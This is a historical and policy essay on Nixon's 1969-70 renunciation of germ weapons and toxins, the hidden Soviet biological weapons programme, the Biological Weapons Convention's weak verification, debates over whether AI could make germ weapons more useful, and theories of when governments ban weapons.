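Keeping every method of making toxins open would have undercut Nixon's November announcement. McRae pointed out that a factory making toxins from bacteria could also make germ weapons, so the government would be getting back into biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, the director of the US Information Agency, thought this would spoil the announcement's whole effect.

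Kissinger leaned towards the middle option. He said he was not convinced toxins were useful, but he did not like to rule out all work on them. He also worried that a full ban would reopen the question of chemical weapons, because officials would have to check whether each weapon in the chemical arsenal also occurred in nature. Meselson guesses that Kissinger also did not want to fight Laird, whose help he needed on other matters.

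In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge (1970) also backed the middle option because he thought it would satisfy most critics and still let the Defense Department develop synthetic toxins. The department acknowledged in February, however, that it could not yet make toxins chemically, so the option protected only a future possibility.

Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a full ban. Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, told Kissinger that the case for retaliating with toxins was "not persuasive" when the country already had lethal chemicals. He argued that keeping the option would damage the credibility of the November decision and might stimulate other countries' interest in toxins. In answer to Kissinger's worry, Smith thought the United States could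 give up synthetic toxins and still insist on treating chemical weapons separately in negotiations.

Meselson sent Kissinger a longer version of the case, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970), which argued that nerve agents were better than toxins in almost every important respect. Nerve agents act quickly and penetrate the skin, so an enemy has to wear a full protective suit, while a mask is enough against toxins. A more potent toxin would save weight, but not enough to matter, because a major chemical campaign in Europe would take some tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, and American forces in Vietnam were already using thousands of tons of munitions a day. Meselson also quoted a Washington Post editorial, which said of Nixon that he "can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism," and warned that cheap toxins could give poorer countries a new way to kill whole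 populations.

Nixon made the decision on toxins at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida. According to Meselson's account in Statecraft, Kissinger had recommended the middle option, but Nixon banned all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that only his memorandum's section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon. He added, in cruder words, that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

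Meselson's memory is unreliable on some details. He recalls that his paper contained nothing about a lack of military value, but its first conclusion was that American military requirements for toxins were "no more than marginal". He also misremembers the editorial as contrasting nerve gas with botulism. His central claim, about credibility, is better supported, because Smith made the same point in a memorandum at the time. Meselson stresses how the decision would reflect on the president himself. Tucker, writing about the renunciation as a whole, gives more weight to its use in sending a signal to poorer states and shielding Nixon's Vietnam policy and the chemical arsenal.

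Kissinger's aside matters as much as his remark about credibility. Nixon overrode the Joint Chiefs and Laird to protect his reputation, but the weapon hardly existed and even its defenders gave it a low priority. Vannoy had told the January meeting that, because of the cost, the military would not start a crash programme to make synthetic toxins even if it had permission. Nixon gave up an option that might have become valuable, but he lost almost nothing at the time.

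### Three decisions compared

Nixon made all three decisions in less than three months.

| Weapon | Judged military value | Pressure to give it up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons | Little, beside nuclear and chemical arms | Strong | Given up, November 1969 |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Useful for deterring and answering a gas attack | Strong, and the main accidents involved chemicals | Kept for retaliation, November 1969 |
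| Toxins | Marginal, with some future promise | Strong, because people linked them with germs | Given up, February 1970 |

The contrast between germs and gas is the best evidence that judgments of military value mattered. Nixon decided on both the same day, after the same review and amid the same public hostility, and he kept the weapon that his advisers valued. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had offered a treaty on germs but not on gas, and officials worried that germs could cause an epidemic. Still, the Joint Chiefs had defended gas much harder than germs, and Nixon followed their preference.

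Toxins were physically more like gas than like germs. Neither gas nor toxins can spread from person to person, and McRae told the January meeting that toxins were really chemicals. If physical properties had settled the matter, Nixon could have treated gas and toxins alike. He banned toxins partly because the public thought of them as biological, so keeping them would have made his November promise look false. But this doesn't show that he would have given up a weapon his advisers valued highly, because they rated toxins far below nerve gas.

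Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons shows how giving up one weapon can lead to giving up another. In November officials had asked whether germ weapons were worth keeping. By January they were also asking whether keeping toxins would discredit that renunciation. Nobody had found a new military reason to give up toxins, but Nixon's public promise made them harder to keep because they were so close to what it covered.

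These decisions show that low military value was not enough to make the government renounce a weapon. The germ programme continued for years even though few people in the armed services thought highly of it. Mustard gas is a smaller example. Its critics in the review called it obsolete, Laird wanted to destroy it, and Kissinger recommended doing so in phases. A year later it still made up half of the roughly 33,000 tons of chemical agent in the government's tentative count. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep it until better weapons were ready, because it was a large part of their stockpile.

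The evidence best fits the view that low military value makes renunciation more likely, but only with help from other pressures. Before 1969, the US germ programme was judged to have low value but faced little public or diplomatic pressure, and it continued. In 1969, gas faced strong pressure but was not judged to have low value, and the US kept it. Germ weapons that year had both low judged value and strong pressure against them, and Nixon gave them up. This suggests that renunciation was likely when both conditions held and that neither was enough alone, though three cases in one country cannot show how likely it was in each situation.

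Biological weapons' low military value may still have been necessary for Nixon's decision to give them up in 1969, since he would probably have kept them if Laird and the Joint Chiefs had defended them as firmly as they defended chemical weapons. But his decision does not show that governments never give up a weapon they value. He also gave up toxins against military advice, which comes closest to a counterexample, but the military did not want toxins enough for this to be a real test.

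## Were germ weapons really of little use, and why did the Soviet Union keep them?

Germ weapons could do more than American officials admitted in 1969. Field trials had shown that one aircraft could spread live germs over a very large area. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, signed the treaty and then built the biggest germ programme in history. When Nixon's advisers put a low value on the weapons, they were judging what the United States needed, and other governments did not have to agree.

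### What the field trials showed

In 1964 American forces ran Operation Shady Grove, a series of 20 night-time tests in the middle of the Pacific, which Tucker describes in Issues in Science and Technology. Each time, a Skyhawk attack bomber released a cloud of infectious bacteria from a spray tank, and a steady breeze carried it towards five tugboats carrying caged monkeys, in a line that reached up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test the cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If the aircraft released the cloud at right angles to the wind, it swept more than 1,900 square miles, about four times the area of the city of Los Angeles.

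Tucker concludes that the reasons Nixon gave in public, that germs were uncontrollable and could cause global epidemics, were "demonstrably false". Extensive trials had shown that germs and toxins behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions. Tucker considers the warning about epidemics misleading because none of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

The point about epidemics is nearly right. Mosquitoes carry one of the stocked germs, Venezuelan equine encephalitis, between horses and people, so an attack with it could have started an outbreak that continued after the cloud dispersed. But nothing in the arsenal was likely to cause a pandemic. Nixon's warning makes more sense as a statement about germ weapons in general, since he was also giving up weapons that nobody had yet built, and some of those might have been contagious.

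Tucker's point about predictability holds for the movement of the cloud but less clearly for the effects of an attack. Shady Grove measured how far live germs would travel over open sea, at night, in a steady wind. A commander would also have needed to know how many people in the cloud would fall ill, how badly and how soon. Five years later, during the 1969 review, the government still had little data on this. The details of Shady Grove also come from Ed Regis's history of the programme, and Tucker regrets that its lack of notes limits the value of its revelations.

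The trials weaken the official claim that nobody could tell where the germs would go. Officials could still fairly say that germs were slow and that nuclear weapons made them redundant.

### How a weapon can kill many people and still add little

Cross and Carus reach the opposite conclusion from Tucker, based on what governments did with germ weapons. They note that germ attacks in war have been rare and that only about two dozen governments have organised a programme since 1900. They also doubt that most programmes began with a military purpose. Scientific advisers such as Frederick Banting in Canada and Ishii Shiro in Japan pressed for programmes with only vague ideas of how an army would use the results, and people in some programmes looked for a purpose only afterwards.

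By Cross and Carus's own account, only the United States and the Soviet Union developed the means to spread germs on a large scale. The other governments' failure to use germs therefore shows that few of them thought the weapon worth perfecting, but not whether they would have used an effective one.

Regis offers a different reason for the lack of use. He thinks germs are poor weapons because they are silent, invisible and slow, while an army wants a visible display of force that makes the enemy surrender. Tucker is unconvinced, arguing that a hidden weapon may frighten people more. Veterans of the 1991 Gulf War said the threat of an Iraqi germ attack was among the most stressful parts of the fighting. Tucker adds that germs are well suited to sabotage, and that some attacks may have been mistaken for natural outbreaks.

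Tucker describes what the weapon can do, while Cross and Carus describe what it adds to a government's other weapons. Even a deadly cloud of anthrax adds little for a government with nuclear missiles, as the American planners saw. But a government without them might have no other way to threaten a stronger enemy, which is why some people called germ weapons the poor man's atomic bomb.

Cross and Carus dispute the last step. They say studies of how weapons spread between countries do not show governments using germ weapons as a stopgap while they work towards a nuclear bomb. A state also cannot easily use germ weapons as a deterrent, because it would have to announce that it was breaking a treaty nearly every country has joined. They think states are tempted instead by secret uses such as assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops. Most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence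 and security services, which wanted germs and toxins to kill opponents.

Nuclear weapons did not reliably end a government's interest in germs either. The table lists six countries that have tested nuclear weapons and have also had a germ programme. Its entries for the Western countries follow Cross and Carus, and those for the other three follow assessments in the U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025).

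| Country | First nuclear test | What happened to the germ programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Ended in 1969 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1949 | Continues, according to Washington |
| Britain | 1952 | Ended by the end of the 1960s |
| France | 1960 | Ended by the end of the 1960s |
| China | 1964 | Lasted until at least the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | Continues, according to Washington |

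Three of these governments gave up germ weapons and relied on their nuclear weapons. The other three kept both for decades or still have them. The American argument that germ weapons were redundant was reasonable, but not every government in a similar position accepted it. The Soviet Union is the most important exception because its programme was so large and it helped to write the ban.

### The Soviet programme

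The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of more than 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, with Jens Kuhn. It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified British and American documents. Leitenberg (2014) summarised the findings for the US House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

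The Soviet Union began its programme in 1928, when no other country had one. After the Second World War its scientists learned from the Japanese and American programmes, partly through two books that Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American effort, published openly. At the very end of 1971 the Central Committee approved a massive expansion. The country's leaders already knew what the treaty would require, because Soviet diplomats had agreed on the text with the Americans.

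The expanded programme included 40 to 50 facilities and a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian organisation. According to a summary of the 2012 history by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a secret project called Ferment, which used genetic engineering to develop germs that had never existed in nature. Cross and Carus put the programme's workforce in the tens of thousands.

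Seven or eight of the plants were kept in reserve for war. Leitenberg says that together they could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war with the United States. By comparison, the American stock of anthrax in 1969 weighed 220 pounds. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with systems for delivering them.

The genetic work had gone more slowly. Like older breeding methods, it aimed to produce hardier, more dangerous germs that antibiotics and vaccines could not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* lists genetically altered, antibiotic-resistant germs among the programme's achievements. But Leitenberg found that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains. The laboratories had apparently made new germs that the factories had not yet turned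 into weapons.

The outside world got its clearest sign of the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect it, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. In the 1990s Meselson led a team that worked out where the victims had been when the spores escaped. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The accident is also evidence about how useful the weapon could be, because it showed that even an unintended release could kill dozens of people in an ordinary city.

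The secret came out when the director of one of the main germ laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American officials questioned him, and in March 1990 their governments asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. According to Leitenberg, they raised it as many as fifteen times over the following year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

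Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, admitted in 1992 that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers who had run it, but he didn't dismiss them. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military laboratories to visitors. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996.

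When state funding ended, thousands of scientists had little or no work, and Western governments paid for joint research to discourage them from selling what they knew. Leitenberg says that these projects gave outsiders access to the civilian sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and that virtually none of the programme's weapons expertise seems to have spread abroad. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when he wrote in 2014.

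### What did Soviet leaders think the weapons were for?

Historians know much more about what the Soviet Union built than about why it wanted it. In a review of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) noted that its biggest gaps concern the weapons themselves. Almost nothing is known about how Soviet commanders meant to spread the germs or what part they expected them to play in a war. The history describes only two delivery systems, an aircraft sprayer and a small bomb apparently copied from an American design of the 1950s. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme produced so little, and suspects that the record is incomplete.

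The delivery systems limit the possible targets. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles, although other writers have reported one. Medium bombers could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. The targets would have been NATO forces and bases in and around Europe, and China. The Soviet Union could already hit all of these with nuclear weapons, so the American argument that germ weapons were redundant applied to it too.

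Some people in Moscow seem to have valued germ weapons anyway. The government paid for the programme for more than sixty years and kept factories in reserve for a major war. When Politburo members began to discuss the subject in November 1986, under the name "Special Problems", they considered destroying the stockpile but keeping everything else. They evidently cared more about being able to make the weapons than about having a stockpile. Military officials lied to political leaders about the programme, and in January 1992 they advised Yeltsin to continue it.

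Other facts suggest that the programme served the people who ran it. Carus describes ambitious Soviet biologists who used the military's interest in germ weapons to win funding. Stalin's politics had ruined their science, and they wanted to rebuild it as Western researchers made revolutionary discoveries. According to Leitenberg, the programme depended on a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw military industry. With such backers, the programme could grow even if no one at the top concluded that it would help to win a war.

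The Soviet case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, whichever way one uses it, because the record contains little about how the Soviet high command judged the weapons. The size of the programme suggests that the Soviet Union cheated because it valued them more than the Americans did, which would support the view that governments give up only what they do not want. But that argument depends on knowing what the high command thought.

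Another explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the American renunciation was a hoax. American agencies gave them some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and germ research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme a few months later.

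The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that the false messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the messages influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it kept a programme.

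Leitenberg based the later conclusion on interviews with former officials and senior scientists. The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained never mention the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a decision made in 1971. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating. If Soviet leaders went on believing in it, they did so without confirmation. The Soviet programme was more than forty years old by 1971, so a few false reports are unlikely to have been its main cause.

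### A treaty without inspectors

The British draft of the treaty included on-site checks and a ban on research, but Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet Union had reason to accept this because it had a programme to hide. The United States had already given up its germ weapons and planned to answer a germ attack by other means, so a Soviet violation seemed likely to do it little harm.

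The Joint Chiefs had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1969, when they argued for keeping American germ weapons partly because foreign programmes were hard to detect. An official who thought germ weapons mattered would have been alarmed by a treaty without inspectors. Officials accepted one because they judged the weapons to be of little use, and this is probably the clearest effect that judgement had on the treaty.

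The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the day it came into force, and for fourteen years other governments had suspicions but little proof. Cross and Carus report that American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme as the Cold War neared its end. A former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

How much this harmed the United States depends on how useful the weapons were. If the American planners were right, the Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that would not have changed the outcome of a war and could not reach most American territory. European countries and China were at greater risk because they were within range, and people in Sverdlovsk were harmed too. But the planners had based their judgment on the germs available in 1969, and Soviet scientists were trying to make better ones.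 The treaty had no end date, so going without inspectors meant betting that the weapons would never become much more useful.

Inspectors might not have solved the problem. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biology in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian work look alike and often share laboratories, so inspections would have to be very intrusive and might still miss a violation. This argument is weaker for the Soviet programme than for a small one because, as Cross and Carus accept, large military programmes leave more traces, such as special units, training and exercises. Inspectors with access to Sverdlovsk in 1979 could at least have asked about a specific building.

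The Soviet Union might also not have signed a treaty with inspections. The treaty it did sign did not prevent its programme, but without a treaty the programme would have been legal, and Britain and the United States would have had no legal grounds to demand in 1990 that it stop.

### Has the ban worked?

Nearly every country has now joined the convention. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined that year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, gives the same total and lists four countries that have signed but not ratified and five that have done neither. Other counts are slightly lower, in the American case partly because the United States does not recognise the Palestinian accession.

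Membership says little about behaviour, as the Soviet Union showed. The American findings of April 2025 name four countries:

- **Russia** has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. The United States thinks that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and points to continued renovation of a military laboratory at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons.
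- **North Korea** has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty, which it joined in 1987.
- **Iran** has not given up its intention to research germs and toxins for offensive purposes, although American officials do not know whether its leaders have ordered this.
- **China** has done research on toxins with possible military uses, and has not shown that it destroyed its old programme.

These are one government's findings, and it has kept some of the evidence secret. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the closed Russian laboratories were still working on weapons. Theriot, who reviewed the 2012 history for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, quotes its judgment that the Russian defence ministry retains a "residual ability" to continue the programme "to an unknown extent". The American finding is more definite. Intelligence services have badly misjudged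 germ programmes before. During the Second World War the Allies overrated the German one and had almost no idea how large the Japanese one was.

The treaty's members agreed in 1987 to exchange information about their biological work every year. In 2024, more than 110 of them, about six in ten, did so. But these declarations don't show which countries comply with the treaty. The U.S. State Department says that Russia files every year and reports "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research, without ever mentioning its military sites. China has also filed every year since 1989 but has never disclosed the two places where, according to American officials, it once produced germ weapons.

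The trend in the number of programmes is more favourable. Cross and Carus count ten at the peak in the late 1970s. If the American findings are right, there are now two, or four if Iran and China are included. Since the peak, biology has become far easier to do, and more countries have become rich enough to do it.

The treaty may deserve only part of the credit for this, because many members had already given up germ weapons or had never wanted them when they joined. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays for NTI, cites a study by Carus of 44 countries suspected of pursuing germ weapons since 1915. Carus concluded that 23 had a programme or probably did, 3 only considered one, and 18 never had one. Most of the 23 gave up their programmes before they joined the treaty. Some later programmes, such as those of Iraq and South Africa, ended largely because of regime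 change.

Regis called the American renunciation "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others went on making germ weapons. Tucker finds this too harsh, and thinks that many more countries would have pursued such weapons if the United States had not made them illegitimate. This claim is hard to test because we can't know what would have happened if Nixon had kept the weapons.

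Cross and Carus know of only two governments, the American and the Egyptian, that ever publicly acknowledged a germ arsenal while they had one. They accept that this general secrecy shows that the norm against germ weapons matters. But secrecy also makes the weapons less valuable, because a government can't deter an enemy with an arsenal it denies having, and its troops can't train openly to use one. Although low military value made the ban easier to agree on, some of the uselessness that Cross and Carus see in germ weapons today is probably an effect of the ban.

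### Could AI make germ weapons more useful?

If low military value supports the ban, anything that makes germ weapons more valuable could weaken it. Some specialists think biotechnology and AI are making them more valuable. In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that sophisticated biological weapons are becoming easier to engineer, and that more people will be able to cause a catastrophe. They also suspect that the damage from COVID-19 has made such weapons more attractive. On 7 December 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned diplomats in Geneva that AI could dramatically increase the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

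Cross and Carus think the fear of a new arms race is mistaken. They say people who fear one assume that governments will build a weapon because they can. Biology has advanced enormously since the 1970s, but the number of state programmes has fallen. A government still needs money, organisation and experienced staff, and its designs have to pass physical tests, where computers are less help. They think COVID-19 discouraged interest in contagious weapons by showing that nobody could control them. Brent and McKelvey, whom they name among their opponents, argued in 2025 that people exaggerate how much the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse of AI.

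A scientific revolution helped expand the Soviet programme, because biologists could promise the military new kinds of germs in return for money. Cross and Carus are right that technology works through institutions, but this doesn't make it harmless, since institutions can use a new technology to justify themselves. Yet tens of thousands of people worked for nearly two decades and produced a stockpile of ordinary germs. AI might shorten that work, but the Soviet experience is a reason to expect a long gap between a laboratory success and a weapon an army can use.

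AI could make germ weapons easier to produce or more useful to a government that has other weapons, and much of the dispute confuses the two. The 1969 objections concerned usefulness. Better engineering might answer one of them by making the effects of an attack more predictable. It would do less about the delay while victims incubate the disease, and nothing about redundancy, because a nuclear power would still have its missiles. Easier production therefore changes little for a nuclear power.

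The change would matter more to a government that had no nuclear weapons or wanted to do harm without being caught. Cross and Carus themselves expect germ weapons to be used mainly for assassinations, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's economy. In such attacks, the delay before germs take effect gives the attacker time to get away, and nuclear missiles are no substitute because nobody can use one secretly. The United States has noticed some interest among the countries it suspects. The U.S. State Department judges that China could probably use public AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, and that North Korea can alter germs genetically.

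Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also writing in Paxton's collection, argue that a germ able to cause a pandemic would be useless for attack or deterrence, because it would spread back to the country that released it. If they are right, AI that helped people design such germs would increase the danger without increasing their military value, and governments would still have good reason to keep the ban. A group that wanted a catastrophe would not care about military value. Cross and Carus think only apocalyptic groups would want one, and say that thorough searches have not found any such groups. Yassif and colleagues would rely on keeping the necessary materials and skills away from such groups.

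Fear could also make germ weapons seem more valuable, even if their real value stayed the same. A government that believed its rival was using AI to make better germs might start its own programme, and without inspectors it would be hard to reassure. Cross and Carus answer that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of running secret germ laboratories, and no country is known to have started a programme in response. This is good evidence that accusations alone are not enough to make countries start programmes, but most governments outside Russia's circle did not believe these accusations, and a more credible one might have a different effect.

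Verification is therefore more important now than it seemed in 1972, and governments are discussing it again. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that the treaty's drafters had in mind state programmes growing germs in secure buildings. The relevant skills are now spread across universities, start-ups and contract laboratories, and much of the work moves between countries as data. In 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an effort to use AI to monitor compliance. Giordano finds this promising but warns that violators could adapt the same tools to avoid detection.

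The treaty's members have a working group on strengthening the convention, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification. According to SIPRI, procedural deadlock stopped the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025. After the group's August 2026 session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a body to review new science and continuing disagreement over export controls. The group then had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference of all members in 2027.

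## Does low military value predict which weapons are given up?

Low military value predicts which weapons governments give up better than any other single factor, but not reliably. Governments have abolished some weapons they had recently paid to modernise. They have also limited nuclear missiles, the most powerful weapons they own, without abolishing them. Their choices also depended on how easily they could detect cheating and whether another weapon could do the same job.

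### What makes a weapon hard to ban

In a 1928 book on aerial bombing, M. W. Royse argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less the rules of war tend to restrict it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier weapons, likewise attributes restraint over biological weapons and gas to their limited effectiveness.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, went through centuries of attempts to regulate weapons, from the crossbow to the cluster bomb, and picked out six properties that seem to matter:

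- Effectiveness: governments rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies whom other weapons cannot reach.
- Novelty: the record is mixed, because governments accepted early limits on gas and germs but refused them on nuclear weapons.
- Deployment: armies resist losing a weapon that they already have in service.
- Medical compatibility: a ban is easier if field hospitals cannot treat the wounds, as with fragments that X-rays do not show.
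- Disruptiveness: established powers try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and they nearly always fail, as the medieval Church did with the crossbow.
- Notoriety: public disgust, which campaigners can build up, makes a ban easier.

Watts thinks effectiveness is probably the most important of the six factors. Flame weapons cause terrible suffering, and campaigners have worked hard to outlaw them, but armies keep them because they reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches better than almost anything else. Governments did agree to restrict their use near civilians, so they may accept rules on how a weapon is used even when they won't give it up.

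Governments can also judge the same weapon's effectiveness differently. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft were being developed, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Britain had refused the first ban but supported the second because it feared that air power would undermine its naval power. A government can therefore want a ban because a weapon is valuable, if it expects its rivals to gain more from it. But such a ban needs the rivals' consent, and in 1907 the leading air powers did not give it.

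Uncertainty about a weapon's effectiveness can also prevent agreement. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the six properties to these weapons and concluded that governments were unlikely to accept meaningful limits soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, offer a slightly different theory, in which governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. Horror includes the injuries a weapon causes, its danger to civilians and its tendency to upset the political order or start an arms race. Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most, since governments have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. But they think it is too simple to say that governments can ban only useless weapons. Gas is still useful, as the threat of it alone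 forces enemy soldiers to wear masks. Most armies have given up this advantage because they dislike the suffering gas causes and expect the enemy to use it in return.

According to Scharre and Lamberth, governments that want a ban also need a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids, the ability to obey it in war, and some way of checking on each other for it to work. It helps if only a few countries have to agree. Simple rules such as "no gas" have held up better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, for example, governments tried to limit how submarines and bombers could attack, but the limits collapsed once commanders found them impractical.

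### When does cheating pay?

A little arithmetic shows why value and checking depend on each other. A government that has signed a ban can compare its gain from secretly building the weapon (G) with its loss if the others catch it (C). If p is the chance that they catch it, the government does better by keeping the ban when

G < p × C

The chance of detection therefore has to be greater than G divided by C. In the illustrative numbers below, the cost of being caught is 20.

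| Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 25 | 125%, which is impossible |

A ban on a nearly useless weapon can survive with poor checks, but the more useful the weapon, the better the checks must be. Once the gain from breaking the ban passes a certain point, no checks are good enough unless the punishment also grows.

An honest party loses if its rival cheats without being noticed, so it compares the benefit of the treaty with the expected harm from cheating. Suppose, again for illustration, that the treaty is worth 3 to it and that it sees a 30% chance of undetected cheating. If the cheating would do harm of 5, the expected loss is 1.5 and the treaty is worth signing. If the harm would be 40, the expected loss is 12, and the government should refuse to sign unless inspectors can bring the chance below 7.5%. The United States was in the first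 situation when it accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspectors. Low military value thus helps a ban by reducing both the gain from cheating and the harm it does to honest parties.

The penalty for being caught depends on how other governments respond, and they may do little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, says that Washington is usually reluctant to confront a country that breaks an agreement, because it wants to protect the negotiations. If that cuts the penalty in the example from 20 to 10, deterring a country that would gain 2 by cheating takes a 20% chance of detection, and even certain detection would not deter one that would gain 15.

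Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked out a fuller version, in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. If the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, an agreement is possible when

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

The left side is the expected punishment. S is what the two states together save by having an agreement, and a cheating state risks losing its share of that. The square brackets contain the chance of being found out. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows about it. If it doesn't succeed, the watcher still notices it with probability τ. With λ at 5% and τ at 50%, the chance of being found out is 52.5%. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is the value of having the new weapon, V is what the cheating state would get if caught and punished, and k is the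 cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

The model changes the simple arithmetic by letting both the punishment for cheating and the gain from it vary. The punishment depends on how much an arms race would cost both sides. A powerful weapon raises the temptation to cheat, but it may also make the race more expensive and the agreement more worth keeping. The gain depends on how quickly inspectors catch the cheating. If they catch it at once, the other side can respond at once, and the cheating state ends up no better off than it would have been without a treaty. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that if inspections were good enough and had no side effects, two states could agree to limit any weapon, however tempting.

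An inspector who visits a base to look for one weapon also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think this side effect is the main reason arms control is rare. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections in the 1990s because its leaders believed that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without them. Warships were the exception, since spies could count large ships in a dockyard without inspections.

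Military value still matters, because a more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring, which reveals more secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that a government can accept looser checks on a limit of one hundred nuclear warheads than on a limit of zero. A few hidden warheads would matter much less to a country with a hundred of its own than to a country with none. A valuable weapon is therefore easier to cap than to abolish.

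### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Checking is also harder when a weapon resembles something peaceful. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in all. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because the inspector sees more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

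| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements are easiest. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements are possible with spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible with close inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. Agreements almost always fail. |

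Limits on long-range missiles are the best evidence that these properties matter apart from military value. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing missile numbers. The Americans could not distinguish Soviet military missiles from space rockets, so they asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits even though the missiles were at least as valuable as before.

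Researchers disagree about what made the agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better spying, including satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but note that a 1971 American intelligence assessment stressed the visible differences between the two kinds of rocket. On either account, the agreement came from a change in what each side could see, not in how much it wanted the weapon.

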